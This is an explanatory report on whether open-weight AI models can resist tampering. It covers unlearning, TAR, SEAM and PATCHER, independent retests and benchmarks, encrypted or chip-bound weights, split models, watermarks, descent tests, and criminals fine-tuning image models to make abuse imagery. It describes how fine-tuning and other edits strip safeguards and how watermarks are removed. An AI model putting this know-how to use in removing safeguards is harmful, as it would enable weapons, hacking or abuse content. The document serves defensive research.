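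No amount of training can make a model impossible to alter, because anyone who has its weights can change them. They could even overwrite all of the weights by training the model again from the beginning, which would remove every safeguard. Removing a safeguard therefore never requires more computing than training a similar model from scratch. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, exclude attackers with that much computing from their tests, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

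*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time. But the comparison overstates the security of AI models in one respect, because a burglar has to open every safe separately, while everyone can use a model that one person has altered.

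Any serious test of a defence has to measure how useful the model still is, as well as how well it resists modification. A developer could get excellent resistance by replacing all the weights with random noise, but the model would be useless.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after pre-training. The developer collects text on the unwanted subject and text on what the model should retain. Further training then makes the model do badly on the unwanted subject while it still performs normally on other subjects. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards random noise when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

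Fine-tuning can reverse most of the effect of RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of biology related to weapons from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Its score on multiple-choice questions about that subject fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, and its general knowledge hardly suffered. They then fine-tuned copies of the model in 26 different ways, and the average score went back up to 64.9%.

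Casper and colleagues report that testers have consistently undone even the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lasted far longer, probably because unlearning mostly makes knowledge hard to reach, while filtering keeps the model from acquiring it.

### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins with an unlearning stage much like RMU, then repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it so that the attacks fail.

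This second stage has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that a similar attack would be less successful. It then discards the attacked copy and repeats the process with the adjusted model. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times for each subject.

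In mathematical terms, the software looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The term attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed. E[ ] means the average over a set of simulated attacks, which came in six kinds for biology. L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the model still behaves normally on harmless text before any attack. The fixed numbers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each goal counts, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

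The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious option is to reward the model for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When the researchers tried this, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then came down again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(w) × ln p(w)

where p(w) is again the model's probability for token w. If there were only two tokens, a model that gave each of them 50% would have an entropy of 0.69, and one that gave them 99% and 1% would have an entropy of 0.06. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so its entropy can reach about 11.8. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, measured on dangerous text after the attack. Minimising it gives a model that is still guessing almost at random about that text once the attacker has finished. By the end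 of the training, this held at every one of the 64 steps.

L_retain is the sum of two terms measured on harmless text: the standard error in predicting the next token, and the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations before the second stage. This distance rises if the model starts to process ordinary text differently.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the model 64 steps later requires too much computation for a model of this size. As an approximation, the software calculates which change would make the attacked weights safer and applies that change to the original weights.

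### What TAR gained and what it cost

The table gives the average results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a separate TAR model for each subject. Every test question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | Dangerous subject, before tampering | Dangerous subject, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
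| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | Unlearning (RMU) | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Hacking | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Hacking | Unlearning (RMU) | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Hacking | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On average, TAR resisted tampering far better than unlearning alone, but it also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The biology model's score fell from 42 points above guessing to 30, losing roughly 30% of that margin. Developers can choose a milder version by setting λ_TR to 1 instead of 4, which gave a general-knowledge score of 62.5% but raised the score after tampering to 39.9%.

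The averages also hide the most successful attacks. In biology, most of the 26 attacks left the TAR model's accuracy close to random guessing, but four restored it to 60% or more, and the best reached 68%. An attacker can try several approaches and keep the one that worked, so the best attack is a better guide to the danger than the average. By that measure, the biology safeguard did little more than make attackers search for an attack that works.

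Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals, with weaker results. After tampering, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR training had also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. Before tampering, prompting alone drew harmful answers from the TAR model more often than from the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%).

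Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model, within limits. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts for two passes raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its score on dangerous biology. But if the user's data contains some of the forbidden material, the tuned model may perform poorly. A hospital or a vaccine company might well have this problem. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge it, and also say that people can eventually get around a defence like theirs.

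### Models meant to break when altered

Some researchers try to design defenses that make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, leaving it useless to the attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one such defense, SEAM, as making the attack backfire.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, which gives the direction of change that would raise the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, g₁, with the gradient for ordinary answers, g₂, by their cosine similarity:

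cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM's training pushes the result towards −1, so any step that makes the model better at harmful answers should make it worse at everything else.

TAR has a similar effect, though this isn't its aim. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also lost its general ability. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's responsibility.

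A failed attack on a self-disabling model ruins only the copy that the attacker was working on. The attacker can reload the original file and try something else. Each failed attempt may cost only a few dollars, and the self-disabling mechanism gives no protection against an attempt that succeeds.

### What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

The inventors of a defence normally choose the attacks they test it against. Qi and colleagues retested two published defences, TAR and RepNoise, mostly using the original models, data and settings. TAR's inventors had at first claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps. RepNoise also scrambles activations on harmful material, and its inventors had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

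Qi and colleagues' main change was to run each test five times. Fine-tuning software normally shuffles its examples, and a different order can give a different result. For all three of the TAR attacks they repeated, the attacker's best run of the five brought the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. With RepNoise, the best runs at two of the three settings produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence. The inventors' own numbers fell within the wide range of the new results, but each came from a single run.

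That spread helps an attacker who can try more than once. If one attempt in three succeeds, five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)^5).

Tamirisa and colleagues looked into the discrepancy and found that widely used training software had been overriding their shuffling instructions, so their tests had covered only data orders already used in TAR training. They corrected this, and in their published paper they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They still see consistent protection for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, and agree that results vary at 1,000, the length that Qi and colleagues used.

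Qi and colleagues also doubt that these methods remove knowledge at all. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing in the standard biology test, but got more than 45% right when asked the same questions in another format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to forbidden material that had slipped into their harmless training text, and a retrained version no longer had the weakness. But the new version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. In some tests, its score on dangerous biology also largely recovered after fine-tuning on data that was supposed to contain nothing on the subject, which could not happen if the knowledge had really been removed.

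As of late 2026, a single test run can still make the worse defence look better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, on a harmfulness score where lower is better. In the first run of one test, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON scored 27.5. In two further runs, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored about 24.6 both times.

In a 2026 survey of the field, Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred training steps. The gap is uncertain because the units differ, and several hundred steps with large batches can process tens of thousands of examples. For TAR, where both figures are in steps, the reported resistance was about ten times what outside testers confirmed.

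### TamperBench

Part of the trouble is that each group has used its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had published with built-in defences. For each pairing of model and attack, software ran 40 trials with different settings to find the most damaging version of the attack.

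They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge. Without this rule, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, although its general score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

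All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the highest harmfulness score by 0.12. But its general score was about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

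Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four, including a self-degrading design called SDD, left the average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' abilities, and the harmfulness remained. The seventh, TAR, helped a little on one model and had no effect on the other two. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave no sign that larger models are more resistant.

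The defences did better against weak attacks. The researchers limited the fine-tuning to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples, and adjusted the defences to suit. Under these conditions, one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. An attacker has no reason to accept such limits, but a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages, a few of them nasty, may accidentally do something quite similar. Preventing such accidents seems to me the best use for these defences at present.

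TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses requests after being modified. It does not cover models that never learned the relevant knowledge, so its bleak results are not evidence against filtering training data.

### TamperTest and the whole course of an attack

Most tests measure a model before an attack and again at the end. A defence that holds for 400 steps and then collapses gets the same result as one that collapses after 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point t they calculate

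TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions on dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add the score up over the whole attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published values all lie below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack rather than totals.

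Suppose a model's capability stays at 0.6, and its safety drops from 0.75 to 0.35 when the defence fails. Its score, the product of the two, then drops from 0.45 to 0.21. If the defence fails at step 400 of 500, the average score is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.40. If it fails at step 50, the average is about 0.23.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. They suggest that its carefully made training data may be the reason, which would fit the results on filtering. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the similar Llama 3.1 8B without any defence scored 0.316. With only 100 questions in each test, that difference is too small to be meaningful. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

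TAR's last place needs careful interpretation. Over the attack, its safety was 0.917 and its capability 0.144. That safety score means the model got only about 8% of four-option questions right, far fewer than by guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers at all. TRI counts this against the defence, so a model that disabled itself perfectly when attacked would score badly. For the public, though, it is good if a dangerous model stops working in an attacker's hands. The stronger objection to TAR, from TamperBench, is that the model loses much of its ability before anyone attacks it.

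### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacker stops after 64 steps, but a real attacker can continue. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. However, TAR runs a new attack for every update, so long attacks require a great deal of computation.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a cheaper way, called PATCHER. The software runs a simulated attack of 300 steps and records how far it moved each weight. This record, δ, is the attack vector. The software then uses the same δ for 1,000 defensive updates before it runs a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. The updates reduce

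α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the model's error in producing safe replies and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to give safe replies both as it stands and with the attacker's changes added on top. The whole process took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. It then gave harmful answers to 18.2% of one set of requests, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one with TAR. Each figure is an average over five runs, which follows part of Qi and colleagues' advice.

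Protection was much weaker when the attack used unfamiliar data. On one such set, the model gave harmful answers 71.4% of the time, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's data set grew, and simulating more than 300 steps brought little further gain. The 2,000 steps were four times TAR's 500, but each used only four examples, so the model processed 8,000 in all, compared with about 32,000 in most of TAR's attacks. PATCHER looks like progress against small attacks on small models, but given what happened to earlier defences, I would wait for outsiders to repeat the tests before relying on it.

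### Changes other than fine-tuning

Nearly all of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model, but someone with a copy can alter its behaviour in other ways, some of which involve no training. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against such changes. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. They counted a request as answered if any of many attempts worked, which makes the figures higher than a single attempt would give. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. When the researchers added training against one of these changes, the attacks' success rates fell by 10–20%.

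*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same pattern in three other models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Changes that required fewer resources than fine-tuning substantially increased harmful answers.

These results are what one would expect if the knowledge is still in the model. A self-disabling model breaks only when somebody trains it on harmful material, so an attack that avoids such training does not trigger the mechanism. A figure for resistance to fine-tuning is therefore at best an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because another method may take less.

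### Do thousands of steps cost anything?

A future defence might withstand thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If 1,000 steps cost $10, a defence would have to withstand 10 million steps to raise the cost of an attack to $100,000, and nobody has tested a defence against anything close to that number.

Tampering with a model used to require skill as well as money. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the need for skill is disappearing. If an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, little stands in the way except the cost of computing. This is a serious point in 2026, when models can carry out long programming tasks with little help. It applies especially to defences that fail only under certain settings, because software is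 good at the repetitive work of trying out settings.

The usual reply, which O'Brien and colleagues made about filtering, is that the obstacle is finding suitable text, not paying for computing. Casper and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find that text.

I think the reply works well for filtering but poorly for most of the methods in this section, because refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start from a model that already has the knowledge. The few examples needed to undo refusals don't have to contain rare expertise. The recovery Qi and colleagues saw suggests that even "unlearned" biology knowledge can return without training on a large collection of dangerous papers.

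Leaving data out of training also protects the public only while nobody can get the same help elsewhere. If another open-weight model of similar ability has the knowledge and weaker safeguards, an attacker will use that one, and the developer of the resistant model will have made it less useful for very little benefit. Resistance is most useful in a model that is clearly ahead of other downloadable models. Those models are also the largest, but the published defences have mostly been tried on models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

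## Can encryption, special hardware or hidden marks keep control of a released copy?

Filtering and tamper-resistant training leave the holder with ordinary weights, which any computer with enough memory can run and alter. A developer can instead restrict how the holder can use a copy by encrypting the weights, tying them to a particular chip or withholding part of the model. Some of these methods slow the model only slightly, but a model released this way is no longer open-weight. Hidden marks and tests of whether one model was derived from another help people recognise a copy after it has spread, but they don't stop anyone from running it.

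### Weights that decrypt only inside a protected chip

The owner of an ordinary phone can read an app's model from memory once the phone has decrypted it. Many processors now contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the phone's operating system cannot access. A developer can set the model's weights to be decrypted only there.

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a system for the protected area found in many phone chips. The encrypted model sits in ordinary storage. When the user asks a question, the protected area takes over a block of memory, loads and decrypts the weights, runs the model and passes out the answer. A simple version delayed the first token from Llama 3 8B by 11.6 seconds. They removed most of this delay by decrypting later parts of the model while the chip computed with earlier ones. The first token then took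 5% to 28% longer than without protection, and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly. They tested the system on a small development board, so results on a real phone might differ.

The same idea works for much larger models in data centres. Before the developer's server sends the decryption key, it requests a signed report from the customer's hardware of the software it has loaded. If the customer has altered the program to save the weights, the report won't match and the server can withhold the key. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights on newer chips and measured losses of about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. The loss was 30–40% when the software was badly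 configured. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor in this field, and they measured only speed and assumed the chips were secure.

The holder of a protected copy can give it any prompt and try to get around its refusals that way. They can't fine-tune it or alter its internals to remove the refusals unless the approved program allows it, so the cheapest ways of removing a model's safeguards no longer work. They can still train another model on its answers.

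How long this lasts depends on the hardware. Wang and colleagues left out physical attacks because the phone chips they used do not encrypt their memory. They also left out attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. These are large exclusions when the likely attacker owns the phone.

### Tying a model to one chip

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure chips to enforce licences, so that a buyer could not move the weights to a second device. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues looked for locks that need no special security hardware.

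Their "hard" locks start from a fingerprint, a number that one chip produces reliably and others don't. The developer encrypts the weights with a key made from the fingerprint. Each time the model loads, the computer measures its chip's fingerprint and uses it to decrypt the weights. On the wrong chip, the decrypted weights are useless. The accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 95.4% to 10%, the same as guessing.

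How hard the lock is to break depends on the fingerprint it uses. One possible fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Clifford and colleagues needed 0.3 to 2.7 seconds to try each value on their test model, so trying them all would take between four days and a month on one processor. A larger model would take longer to test, but an attacker could skip the search by renting the right kind of chip, because cards of the same design gave the same number. A better fingerprint is the random pattern in which a chip's memory cells settle when it powers up, which differs between individual chips and has too many possible values to guess.

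"Soft" locks only make a model worse or slower on chips other than the intended ones. The developer fine-tunes the model to work well in a compressed format that some chips handle directly, and badly in the formats that other chips prefer. Other chips can imitate the intended format in software, but this roughly halved the speed of a model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining removed some soft locks after about five passes through the data, though others held up better. The locks were applied only to small models, the largest with around 110 million weights.

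Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker has the locked file but not the approved machine. This leaves out the paying customer, who has both, and whose machine decrypts the weights into ordinary memory. They acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own. Two years later, *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) says there is still no lock that works on unmodified everyday hardware and prevents offline copying.

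### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer can also give the user most of a model and keep a small, essential part on its own server. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) designed one such method, *SLIP*, for cases where the attacker fully controls the user's machine.

Each layer of a model multiplies its input, *a*, by a large table of weights, *W*. The developer splits some of these tables into two that add up to the original:

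W = S + D

S holds the few patterns that matter most and stays on the server. D holds everything else and goes to the user. To compute W × a, the two machines then do the following:

1. The server picks a random mask, *r*, and works out D × r in advance.
2. It sends a + r to the user's machine.
3. The user's machine multiplies this by D and returns the result.
4. The server subtracts D × r, which leaves D × a, and adds S × a.

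Suppose the tables are single numbers, with S = 5, D = 2 and *a* = 3. The server adds a mask of 10 to *a* and sends 13. The user's machine multiplies this by D and returns 26. The server subtracts 20 (10 × 2), adds 15 (5 × 3) and gets 21, which is 7 × 3. Without the mask, a user who saw enough inputs and outputs of the same layer could solve for S, as in simultaneous equations.

Refael and colleagues studied splitting a model so that the user holds most of it and the rest stays hidden. In some kinds of layer, removing fewer than ten patterns from one block was enough to ruin the model's predictions. They then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning it. This largely failed when the user held 92% to 97.5% of the model, but became easier when more was exposed. They also proved that the exchange of messages leaks nothing more about the hidden part, provided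 that the exposed part is itself safe to hand over and the user's machine follows the agreed steps. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) develops the formal analysis further. Casper and colleagues are less confident about split models in general, because attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts and nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or of the hidden part.

Speed is a bigger problem than the simulation suggests. In that simulation, based on a simplified Llama 2, the server did only 1.5% of the work, and communication added 71 milliseconds to 150 milliseconds of computing. But every split layer needs its own exchange with the server. With 11 split layers and a connection that takes 80 milliseconds for a round trip, these exchanges would add nearly a second per token. The server must also prepare a new mask every time, and computing D × r takes as much arithmetic as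 the multiplication the server hands over. The 1.5% figure apparently leaves out the work of preparing masks.

A split model runs faster when it is split in fewer places. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system that keeps the first and last layers of a 12-billion-weight model on the user's machine and the middle layers in the cloud, which needs only one exchange at a time. Over an 80-millisecond connection, the system produced about eight tokens a second. That is fast enough to read along with, but a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would take about 20 minutes. Cunningham built the system to hide users' text from the cloud company and did not test whether a user could rebuild the missing layers.

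### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone can encrypt 3 and 4, have a server multiply them, and get back an encrypted 12 without revealing any of the three numbers to whoever runs the server. A language model also needs operations such as exponentials and division, so programmers approximate these with long sums and products. The encrypted numbers can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the server has to refresh them, which is slow.

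Most of this encryption research protects the user's prompt from the company running the model. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100. An earlier design took 1,652 seconds on the same task. Their server holds the weights unencrypted, so the system gives a developer no control over a released copy. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports a best speed of 1.61 seconds per token for a scheme that encrypts only part of the computation.

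To keep control of a copy, the developer would have to release the weights in encrypted form. The key that decrypts the answers would normally decrypt the weights too, so the developer would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer itself. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which only the developer can encrypt inputs for the model, through an online service. They put the practical limit of existing systems at tens of millions of weights. The 8-billion-weight result is for a far larger model, but six minutes for a short prompt is hardly practical, and encrypting the weights as well would add computation. For now a customer would do better to use the developer's ordinary service.

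### Where a restricted copy is useful

| Arrangement | What the holder can still do | Cost in speed | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected chip | Use the model, but not read or alter it unless the chip fails | 1–8% in most tests; up to 28% for the first token on a phone chip | 229 billion weights in a data centre; 8 billion on a phone chip |
| Hardware lock | Anything on the approved chip, including copying the decrypted weights | Very little on the approved chip; about half speed elsewhere with a soft lock | About 110 million weights |
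| Split model | Use it while connected, and retrain the exposed part | About 50% more time in a simulation; more on a slow connection | 7 billion weights, or 12 billion in a system built for privacy |
| Encrypted computation | Run it only with the developer's help | Minutes for a short prompt | 8 billion weights, with the weights themselves unencrypted |

Casper and colleagues point out that such releases are not open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. *OML* (2024) divides openness into four properties: people can inspect a model, run it locally, change it and keep their data private. A copy in a protected chip can provide local use and privacy. That is enough for a hospital that wants its records to stay in the building, but of little use to a researcher who needs to study the weights.

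Paid software is the most natural use for protected chips. A company selling an offline translation program mainly wants to stop casual copying for a few years, and the chips already seem fast enough for that. A model that could help someone build a weapon needs much stronger protection, because a single extraction would permanently defeat the protection.

A developer could also release restricted copies as a trial, to see how people use the model and fix problems before full release. A split model suits this better than a protected chip. In SLIP the server receives every input, but if a chip keeps prompts private, the developer can't learn about misuse from it. A hosted service with fine-tuning may be better than either. Casper and colleagues suggest that during such a trial the developer would usually not restrict the training examples, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. They examined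 technical reports from the makers of popular open-weight text, image and video models, and none mentioned a staged release.

### Marks in what a model produces

A service can hide a mark in text as the model writes it. In one common method, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the program slightly raises the scores of one half. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half and compare that with chance:

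z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

where *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the number of favoured ones. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would be favoured. If the count is 140, z is 5.7, which would happen by luck less than once in ten million texts. An image service can do something similar with faint changes to the pixels.

The program that runs the model adds these marks, so anyone who holds a copy can switch them off. For open-weight models, researchers therefore try to build the mark into the weights. One approach trains the model to imitate marked text until it favours the same tokens without the program's help. Others train it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights that a detector can look for directly.

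Such marks weaken when people change the model. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested four of them on Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning it on ordinary web text for 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. All four became harder to detect, although the paper's own method lasted best. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can leave the mark strong in general text but weak in its replies to instructions, which are most of what a chatbot writes. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested marks against fine-tuning, merging, quantization (storing each weight less precisely) and pruning (deleting weights that matter little). Casper and colleagues conclude from such work that any of these common changes can make a mark undetectable.

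Merging, in which people average the weights of two or more models to combine their skills, does surprising damage according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026). Simple arithmetic suggests why. If the unmarked model has weights θ and the mark adds a small change δ, averaging the two gives

(θ + δ + θ) / 2 = θ + δ/2

so half the mark has gone. The paper found that merging with the unmarked original is a good stand-in for the worst case, and it proposes a training method that makes marks more resistant. A developer can make this harder by never publishing an unmarked version.

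The detectors also flag some unmarked text by mistake. *OpenStamp* measured detection at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. That is a reasonable standard for comparing methods, but a website that checked a million unmarked posts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Descent tests, which check whether one model was derived from another, do not need a hidden mark. Fine-tuning changes a model only a little, so the tests can look for a descendant's resemblance to its parent.

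*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to calculate how likely it is that two separately trained models would be as similar as the two being compared, if both sets of weights are available. A very low probability is strong evidence that the models are related, but it cannot show whether one came from the other or both came from a third.

If the suspect model is available only through a service, testers have to compare answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends varied prompts to the suspect and the possible parent, and checks whether they agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated models. Changing the prompt or settings can distort such comparisons, so *Stemma* (2026) sorts answers into a fixed set of choices and ignores the wording. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces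 of the order in which the original model saw its training data. This method can test a piece of text as well as a model, but it needs the developer's training records and is fairly resource-intensive.

*TokenPrint* (2026) compares two models by giving each the same 250 factual prompts and listing the tokens each ranks as most likely. The score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. A model compressed to 8 bits per weight scored 0.92 against its original, and at 4 bits it scored 0.82–0.85. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, so a heavily compressed copy can score barely higher than a different model.

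The test is less reliable after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from a shared base scored 0.39 on average, compared with 0.22 for models with no known connection. But models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, so a high score may reflect shared data instead of a shared base. For five models whose ancestry was public, the method ranked the true parent first once and second four times, which makes it useful for narrowing a search but weak as proof.

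Casper and colleagues also note that existing methods mostly assume a model derives from a single parent, although merged models are increasingly common, and that the methods have seldom been tested against someone trying to hide a model's origin. They add that comparing every model on Hugging Face with every other would take millions of tests.

### A harmful image model appears online

Suppose a hosting site finds a new image model, posted under an invented name, that produces sexual images of real people. The uploader says it is entirely their own work. The same reasoning applies, but investigators would need tests designed for images, because most of the figures above come from text models.

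If the file is an exact copy of a known model, a checksum will show it. If someone has altered it, investigators can download the weights and run a descent test. A clear match would disprove the uploader's story and might support a claim that they broke the original model's licence. It would not show who altered the model, because anyone could have downloaded the original and the uploader may only be sharing someone else's version. It also would not show that the original developer built in the harmful ability, which could have come from later fine-tuning.

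A hidden mark could help trace a leak if the developer never released the model publicly but sold it to customers, with a different mark in each copy. The mark in a leaked copy would show which customer's copy it came from, but not whether the customer, an employee or a thief released it. Two customers could weaken both their marks by averaging the weights of their copies. In a public release, every downloader gets the same mark, so it can identify the model but not who used it.

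Investigators may have only the images. A surviving mark would be good evidence that the images came from the marked model or a model derived from it, and could link pictures from several websites to one source. It wouldn't identify the person who typed the prompt. If investigators found no mark, the images might have come from another model, or from this one after somebody had removed the mark by fine-tuning.

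The site could use a match to remove the model and look for the same model under other names. The mark would not stop people who had already downloaded the model from making more images with it.

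## What have altered models been used for, and how dangerous are they?

The clearest documented harm from altered models is sexual imagery of children. The best-known terrorism and hacking cases involved hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights the attackers had not altered. Tests suggest that open-weight models could do more harm than has been documented. The newest ones help with hacking so readily that an attacker has little reason to alter them.

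### Sexual images of children

In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse material, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 looked realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

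Videos followed as the technology improved. The foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. These figures depend partly on where analysts looked, but a change in searching is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

Altered models are central to this problem. The foundation has described offenders fine-tuning freely available image and video models on abuse material. Some of the resulting models reproduce a particular real victim, so a child whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new images. Offenders alter the models and generate the images on their own computers.

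Hosted services can also fail to prevent abuse. In January 2026 the foundation reported sexual images of young girls that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI runs as a service. Because xAI hosts Grok, it could then fix the model for every user.

The best evidence of harm comes from image models, partly because the image is itself the harm. An offender needs no further skill or equipment once the model has made the image, and investigators who find it have direct evidence of the crime. With text models, someone still has to act on the answer to cause harm, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

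### Chatbots sold to criminals

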